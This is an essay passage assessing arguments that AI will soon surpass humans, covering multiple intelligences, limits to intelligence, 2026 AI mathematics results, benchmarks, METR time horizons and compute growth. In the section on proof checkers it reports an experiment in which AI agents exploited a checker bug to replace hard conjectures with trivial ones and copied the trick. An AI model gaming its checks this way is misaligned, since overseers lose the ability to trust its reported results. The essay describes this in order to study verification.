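The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks no such ranking makes sense. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody can do it, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

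Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of a technology policy centre, accepts that intelligence may well have many dimensions but argues that one system can still be more intelligent than another by leading on all of them. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and judgement. Every professional centre fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger because they are better at each of these skills. A reader objected that coaches know the component skills of baseball, while nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. This makes it harder to be sure that a comparison has left nothing out, but one can still compare results task by task without knowing which mental components produced them.

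*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is an April Fools' paper that makes the same point by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people in narrow dimensions.

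The joke works because a cruise ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would care about. It shows that a comparison can involve many dimensions and still be meaningful, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like size. A shipyard can make a hull longer and wider at the same time, whereas improving some mental abilities might weaken others.

In the stronger part of his essay, Kelly argues that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, because he takes it as a law of engineering that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. He points out that 200 years after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at everything the person does physically.

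Trade-offs like these apply most strictly when resources are fixed. A decathlete loses to a specialist sprinter partly because both have one body and the same number of hours to train. An AI developer can add more parameters and data, or connect several specialised models and send each question to the right one. A system can also be better than people at every task without matching the best specialised machine at each. Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than humans could still turn out to be right, but the reason would be that some particular abilities proved hard to build, and he would have to say which.

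When a machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, whether it is "better" overall depends on how much each task matters. Princeton CITP expected this mixed state to last for quite a while, with machines passing people in more and more dimensions over time rather than all at once.

### Whether there is a ceiling

Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". He argues that intelligence is probably finite, like every other physical quantity, and that people might already be at the maximum. Walsh, more cautiously, mentions limits set by physics and others that seem to emerge in complex systems, such as Dunbar's number, the rough cap of 100 to 250 on how many stable relationships a person can keep up. He sees no reason to suppose that people are near any limit on intelligence, but also little reason to be sure that the limit is far above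 them.

Walsh nonetheless predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He objects only to the idea that they would then improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate. In his example, each improvement to a system is half as large as the one before. If the system starts at 1 and first gains a half, its ability approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy correctly replies that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. But that series takes 12,367 steps to reach 10 and more than 272 million to reach 20, so a system that improved this way would have no ceiling but would soon improve extremely slowly.

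Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. Yampolskiy notes that researchers have solved checkers, so a program can play it perfectly and no greater intelligence could play it better. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly themselves. A system can be "far better" than people only at tasks where they leave room for improvement, and the amount of room varies by task.

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, the slowness of experiments on living things, and problems that no computer can solve efficiently or at all. They add that these limits are of little help in predicting what a system will be unable to do. For example, perfect chess would require a search that no computer could complete, yet programs use shortcuts and good guesses to play far better than any person. Walsh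 points out that for some problems even the best shortcuts give poor answers. Those problems would limit machines as well as people.

Chess is also evidence against Kelly's suggestion that people may already be at the maximum. Garry Kasparov had centuries of study to draw on and still played well short of the limit. One game proves little about thinking in general, but each additional field in which machines surpass the best people makes it less likely that human ability is the maximum.

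### The abstraction barrier

Training could also limit how far AI systems surpass people. Alexander Lerchner, another member of Genewein's team, has proposed one such limit, which he calls the abstraction barrier. Present systems learn mostly from what people have written, so they adopt existing human concepts such as "force" and "gene". If they can't form new concepts from raw observation, they may never get beyond the range of human ideas, and any superiority they have will come from speed and memory.

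The proposal comes, unusually, from an argument about consciousness. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that a physical device computes only if someone divides its continuous voltages into meaningful states such as 0 and 1. He thinks only an experiencing agent, or "mapmaker", can do this, and concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but never have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that he is arguing mainly against machine consciousness.

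The abstraction barrier depends on the additional claim that discovering a concept requires experience, which is doubtful. Although engineers decide which voltages count as 1, nobody chooses in advance which patterns a network will find in a million photographs. A pattern that helps predict the next photograph is useful whether or not anything experienced it. So one can accept everything Lerchner says about consciousness and still reject the barrier.

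The barrier is more plausible as a description of what AI has achieved so far. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity. The first is combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The second is exploring an existing set of possibilities, and they place here AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished expert commentators during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The third is creating a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. They judge that AI's achievements belong mostly to the first two. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that a true test would be whether a system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, and said the answer at the time was "clearly" no.

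Genewein and colleagues also suggest ways around the barrier. Large groups of systems might surpass human organisations even if no member had a fundamentally new idea. Systems could also learn from sensors and experiments, not only from text, though they would have to wait for the experiments to finish.

Almost no physicist would pass Hassabis's test. Someone can be an excellent surgeon, programmer or historian without founding a new way of thinking. The barrier, if it exists, limits how far machines could surpass the most original people in history, but it would hardly keep them from beating typical people, or most experts, at their normal work.

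### Mathematics

The clearest evidence that machines can surpass experts comes from mathematics, where a result is either right or wrong and experts have often failed for decades to solve the problems. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had expected that, as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

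By July, someone working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a transformation given by polynomials passes a certain simple test, other polynomials can always undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. If so, something in the model's training helped narrow the search.

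Other results were long proofs. *Computational Complexity's Navier-Stokes and Lean (2026)*, a post on a theoretical computer science blog, reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so people had already found a promising route. In November, according to Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

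Later that month OpenAI released results on linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies every nutrient. Sophie Huiberts, who works in the field, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that they settled its two big open problems. One result is an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the problem's numbers have. The other disproves the conjecture that a short path along the edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

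The most famous problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, which allows zeros off the line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had managed to understand the proof, and one called its implications "staggering".

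On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. Rubinstein's own check at the University of Waterloo, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

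No expert or group of experts had managed this in 167 years. In one respect the result resembles Genewein and colleagues' test, because generations of number theorists had worked on the problem or on the tools for it. But they were not a coordinated team, and Claude started with everything they had published. An expert, Alpöge, also guided it. He says he proposed combining two ideas and chose the setting in which to try them, and Claude then went far ahead of him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta journalist's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A person evidently still added something on the hardest of these problems.

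A sceptic could object that developers publish only their successes, so AI might be solving the famous problems that happen to suit it while its failures at others go unreported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that this was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results, but that for decades people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign. This is a good answer to doubts about the choice of problem, but it doesn't address the choice of field. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check the answers.

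The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows AI's current limits. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Neither people nor AI have determined whether ranks can grow without limit. The searches improved on what people had done, but more through persistence with a human method than through a new idea.

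Finding a proof is also only part of a mathematician's work. Alpöge didn't release an ordinary paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas will take years. But AI is helping with this work too. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which is about 220 times shorter. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

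In this field, AI has done things that the best people could not, which is what the fourth premise predicts. But AI working alone has not been shown to be better than mathematicians at the whole job, which includes explaining results and deciding which questions are worth asking.

### One success and a hundred in a row

A proof checker changes what counts as good performance. If a system finds a proof once in a hundred attempts, the checker throws away the 99 failures and the mathematician gets a theorem. A system that books travel or gives patients their drugs has no such filter, so what matters is how often it goes wrong. The difference is large, as a simple calculation shows if each attempt succeeds or fails independently:

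| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Practically never |
| 10 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | Practically never |
| 90 per cent | Practically certain | 0.003 per cent |
| 99 per cent | Practically certain | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | Practically certain | 90 per cent |

Reports of record-breaking results usually describe a system's best case, shown in the middle column, where a system that succeeds one time in ten can look brilliant. An employer who wants to leave a system to do a long job unsupervised needs to know the dependable case, shown in the last column, where even a system that succeeds 99 times in a hundred can look unreliable.

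The filter also has to work. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many of the others quickly copied the trick, although some reported the cheating and organised a boycott. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have thought the group was doing very well.

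The people who checked the Riemann proof guarded against this. They compared the theorem with a separate copy of the hypothesis, and ran proof-checking programs on an inert export that hidden code in the original files could not affect. Two of the programs came with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Few other fields have comparable checks, and Genewein and colleagues regard finding a practical test for general superhuman ability as an unsolved problem.

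### Learning unfamiliar rules

Critics of AI have said for years that models do well only on tasks that resemble their training data. ARC-AGI-3 tests how they do on unfamiliar ones. It puts the player into small interactive environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), when the test came out in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

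By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, and a review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), reports a score of 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI used the same model in both runs, so the gap of nearly 30 points came from the software around it. The test is supposed to measure how well a system copes with the unexpected, but people who adapt a setup know what sort of test is coming. The standard score is therefore the better guide to how the model would do in a situation nobody had prepared it for. For some purposes the source of the gap hardly matters, because a customer buys the whole system.

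Either way, the remarkable progress in eight months is evidence against the claim that models can't learn new rules. It supports the claim that they can match people, but not that they can far exceed them. Humans could already solve all the environments, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine is better.

### Perception and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, tests AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built these from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86 per cent when a question counted as passed only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

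The best models were unreliable on about one easy question in seven. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. This makes sense if the models misread the image, because even careful reasoning from a misread image leads to a wrong answer.

The figures exaggerate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the questions came from known failures. People would also eventually make a mistake if they had to answer the same simple question repeatedly, with slightly different wording each time, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same rule. Still, a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then misread an easy picture fits poorly with the idea of a mind that is better at everything. On this evidence, the best models are close to people at simple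 perception, but the fourth premise requires them to be well ahead.

### Paid work

Professional work falls between the proof and the picture in how easy it is to check. Some of it can be checked almost as well as Lean checks a proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which would let an ordinary user take control of the computer. Programmers have been examining that code for more than thirty years. A system can confirm such a flaw by trying it, so it could discard its wrong guesses before anyone saw them. METR also reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, which a computer can score too.

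The same list includes groups of AI agents that propose new uses for existing drugs and rank the proposals in tournaments. This check is much weaker. The agents can argue about which drug looks most promising, but only a trial can establish whether it helps patients, and the tournament may reward the most persuasive of these well-informed guesses.

Ordinary office work lacks neat answers, and GPT-6 Astra misses more than a quarter of the marks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday computer programs. A human assistant who fell that far short would need constant supervision. At Anthropic, where people do supervise Claude, it was leading 26 per cent of model research and development by September. This suggests that companies can get a lot of valuable work from a system long before they can leave it unattended.

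An employer would also want to know how much an expert improves the result. Alpöge helped produce the Riemann proof, and a good lawyer may get far more out of a model than a client who doesn't know what to ask. A lawyer working with a model may be better than any lawyer was before, but the fourth premise is about what the machine itself can do. The clearest evidence for that premise comes from tasks the system finished without help, such as most of OpenAI's 377 results.

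### Learning from little

People remain clearly better at learning from small amounts of experience. Vegesna and colleagues estimate that a model's training set holds 150,000 times as much language as a person learns from, and no plausible correction for what children see and touch would make the models more efficient learners than people.

AIXI, a theoretical learner, makes the fewest prediction mistakes possible on average over all computable environments, so it sets an upper limit on sample efficiency. No one can run AIXI, and the limit doesn't measure how close people are to it. But it does mean there is no special reason for the human rate of learning to be the best available.

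After long and wasteful training, models do seem able to learn some new things quickly. A model that works out the rules of a new game in ARC-AGI-3 is learning from very little, though it draws on everything it absorbed in training, just as an adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes draws on years of other games. The need for so much training data matters most where nobody has the data, as with a language that has a few hundred elderly speakers and no written texts. A linguist can learn a good deal of it in a year of conversation, and a model would have to do the same from perhaps a few million words.

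### Hands

Comparing robots with people requires deciding what counts as the brain's cognitive work. Threading a needle, unlike carrying a sofa, takes hardly any muscle. It is hard because you have to see where the thread is and correct the movement from moment to moment, which is perception and planning. An argument about everything the brain does has to include such work, but an argument about only science, law and software doesn't.

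Genewein and colleagues set general robotics aside in their own forecasts, and there are reasons to expect it to progress more slowly than mathematics. Robots depend on visual perception, which was the main source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, and they benefit less from repeated attempts. A model can write a thousand wrong proofs using only electricity, but a robot clearing a table can't retry with a glass it has broken. Simulators help by letting robots practise as often as their developers like, but wet cloth and tangled cable are much harder to simulate than a board game. Kelly's observation about machines and physical work still applies. A factory robot may place parts more accurately than any person but be unable to find a dropped screw under the bench.

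## What "soon" means and how to judge a forecast

Someone who says that robots able to find a dropped screw are coming "soon" could mean when a laboratory first builds one, when a factory can first afford one, or when most factories have bought them. Driverless cars show how far apart these dates can be. A driverless car from Stanford University won a 132-mile desert race in 2005, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in 2026 people still drive most of the world's cars.

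The argument's fifth premise has the same ambiguity. It could mean that someone will have a system that does the brain's work, whatever it costs, that the system will cost less than people doing the same work, or that most employers will be using it. When such a system becomes possible depends largely on research, and when it becomes affordable depends on the price of computing. Wide use also depends on law, habit and trust, which change slowly. Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are sometimes predicting different milestones.

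A forecast also needs a threshold and a standard of comparison. "AI will soon be better than doctors" is too vague to prove wrong. A testable version is that, by the end of 2028, a system working alone will diagnose new patients at ten named hospitals more accurately than the hospitals' own specialists.

### The record of past forecasts

Turing's 1950 forecast could be checked in this way. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would pass for a person in at least 30 per cent of five-minute tests. No program came close by 2000. In 2025, about 25 years later than Turing predicted, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time in five-minute tests run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego.

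Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a worse forecast in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He was wrong, since even now, more than sixty years later, no machine can do all the work of a plumber.

Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, and that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s. At the price of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, that much computing power now costs about $2,000, so he was right about the hardware. He also thought AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, which would put humanlike robots in the same decade. They have not arrived, though the decade has three years left.

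Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing Kurzweil two extra years. Of the 531 judgements, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, 46 per cent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. But investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 by one count and 127 out of 147 by another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing keeps growing exponentially, deserves more trust than his personal judgement, since he seems to make poor use of feedback.

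They also examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made from 1950 to 2012. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. Among forecasts with dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for other people, so expertise made no visible difference. A forecast made in 2012 that put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away would give a date between 2027 and 2037, so some of these forecasts may still prove right.

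More recent forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt looked back on arguments for very fast progress that year, which he had found fairly compelling. If they had been right, AI systems might by then have completed eight-hour programming tasks half the time. GPT-5, which had just come out, reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. But half a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached it on tasks of about twelve hours. Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), now looks too low.

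Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best system would complete 24-hour programming tasks half the time by the end of the year. By March, the result for Opus 4.6 had led her to think this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure for November was 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but the November figure supports her January forecast more than her March view of it.

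### A method for judging forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues suggest taking a forecast apart before deciding whether to believe it. Their method has roughly four steps:

1. Restate the claim so that events could prove it false.
2. Find the assumptions it depends on, including those its author never mentioned.
3. Test these against evidence wherever possible.
4. Where the forecast still depends on an expert's judgement, ask whether experts judge that kind of problem well.

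The second step they propose is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson used the spacing of past upheavals, such as farming and industry, to predict when AI would cause the next one. Armstrong and colleagues reply that a different climate, or a Europe with less coal, could easily have moved those dates, so the spacing looks more like an accident than a law. Moore's law, the long exponential growth of computing power, passes the test more easily, because it's hard to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the last fifty years without something like it.

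The fourth step draws on research showing that experts do best on repetitive problems that divide into parts and give quick feedback, and badly on unique events about which other experts disagree. In 2014, predicting when human-level AI would arrive had nearly all the features of problems that experts handle badly. Credentials were little help either. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who named the field, included people who had built computers and programming languages. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade.

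Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. People can reach some goals with enough work and money, and managers can often predict how long that will take. Other goals need ideas that nobody can schedule. They wrote that if building AI was as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, forecasts of AI would be much less reliable. Twelve years later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude. No one had predicted the month, so insight is still hard to forecast. But computing power grows predictably, and it now seems able to supply some of what used to count as insight.

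The fifth premise contains three claims, about how fast computing will grow, what abilities the extra computing will bring, and how soon people will put those abilities to use. Forecasters now get feedback on computing growth and test results every few months, which is an improvement on 2014. Feedback on real jobs is slower and harder to interpret, and nobody has had any on superintelligence.

### The trend in time horizons

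The trend that forecasters cite most is METR's measure of time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it to express what AI systems can do in terms of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
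2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

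In January 2026 METR put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. If that continues, the horizon *t* months after November 2026 will be

*H*(*t*) = 27 × 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> hours

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the present horizon. That is 2.6 doublings, which would take nine and a half months. The same calculation for longer tasks, and for the slower long-run rate, gives these dates:

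| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.6 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year | 2,000 | 6.2 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| A forty-year career | 80,000 | 11.5 | May 2030 | January 2033 |

No one could measure the last row, because METR would need to time people for forty years. The row shows how quickly an exponential trend extends beyond any evidence that could support it.

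An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the faster rate, this would move the dates in the table by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, the blogger couldn't test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time might also be wrong.

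### Where the measurement fails

METR warned in May 2026 that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few were that long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer set includes much longer tasks, but METR has to estimate how long people would take on them.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, but the finding doesn't explain away the growth since March 2025, when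 the leading horizon was already about an hour.

The recent rate also has a particular cause, which may not last. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. By the test that Armstrong and colleagues propose, this makes the 3.6-month doubling less secure than Moore's law, because the trend would look quite different if developers had not found that kind of training, or had found it five years later.

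METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over eight-hour working days. The people it times are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and AI systems do worse on such work.

METR's November update included some tasks of that sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement is evidently improving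 too, but Matt Putz of METR expects that a trend in it will remain hard to establish.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI work. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

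These ratios make METR's figures look worse than they should. Naam gets 33 and 41 when comparing similar models. The 26.7 hours is also someone's extrapolation, and METR's own measurements in November reached 27 hours only at the easier standard of 50 per cent. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil. If these made up more than a fifth of short tasks, no model could score 80 per cent on short tasks. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain away, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

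The gap's effect on the date depends on whether the gap stays constant. If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, it would trail by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months of data from one company can't show whether it will.

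### Tenfold a year

Part of the growth in ability comes from the growth of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues arrive at their estimate of tenfold a year by multiplying three rates:

1. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
2. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
3. More efficient algorithms have had the effect of multiplying computing power by about 3 each year.

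The product is 11.25, which they round down. All the rates are uncertain, though the first is perhaps the least uncertain. The third is based partly on how much less computing is now needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. A newer estimate of the third rate, based on many benchmarks, is about 6, which would double the product.

These rates also affect how long AI work takes to become affordable once it is possible. Even without more spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. If a system could do an expert's work but cost a thousand times the expert's wage, its cost would fall to that wage in about five years. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to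 13 a year, though competition between companies explains some of that.

More computing might still bring smaller and smaller gains in ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold annual growth in compute would bring one step a year, and progress would slow as soon as that growth did. If abilities rise in proportion to effective compute, the same growth would make them increase exponentially. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve eventually. While growth is still fast, however, nobody can tell from the curve where it will bend.

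### What could slow progress

Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. If the cost of the largest data centre grew at that rate from the $35 billion of Amazon's New Carlisle site, it would reach $3.4 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of the United States' annual economic output. But if spending stopped rising, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, so a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of just under three. The delay could be longer, because algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had less new hardware to test them on.

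Electricity could become a limit sooner. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while computation per watt has been rising about 1.3-fold a year. At those rates, demand for power would double annually, from 30 gigawatts in late 2025 to about 240 by late 2028, which is roughly half of what the United States uses on average. Utilities seldom build that fast. Chip factories also take years to build, so extra money may raise the price of chips before it increases the supply.

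The constraint from data varies more by type of work. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text by having systems learn from their own experience, in simulations and in the real world. This is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm.

People could also decide to slow down AI development. Those who expect the fastest progress are often the most in favor of this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but its forecasts assume no substantial slowdown of this kind. Such forecasts estimate what would happen if that assumption held, and people who take a forecast as a warning could make it wrong by slowing down.

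### AI doing AI research

Progress would speed up if AI systems did more of the research that improves them. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data to find out how far this has gone. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

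This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

The phrase "twice the rate" also assumes a scale on which every point is the same amount of progress. The published part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so the same progress could look fast on one scale and steady on another. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts that name a task, such as a particular month-long job, because whether a system can do it doesn't depend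 on the choice of scale.

Faster research does not necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. He now thinks AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is less sure that the loop can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. A doubling from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would stop any such gain, but the shortage could still take effect later. Some improvements may also work only in much larger models, so extra labour would not make it possible to test them on small machines.

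If one doubling of ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which adds up to 24. Real systems run into limits well before that. If each doubling instead takes slightly longer than the last, AI-driven research brings the date forward but doesn't cause an explosion.

### What forecasters and experts expect

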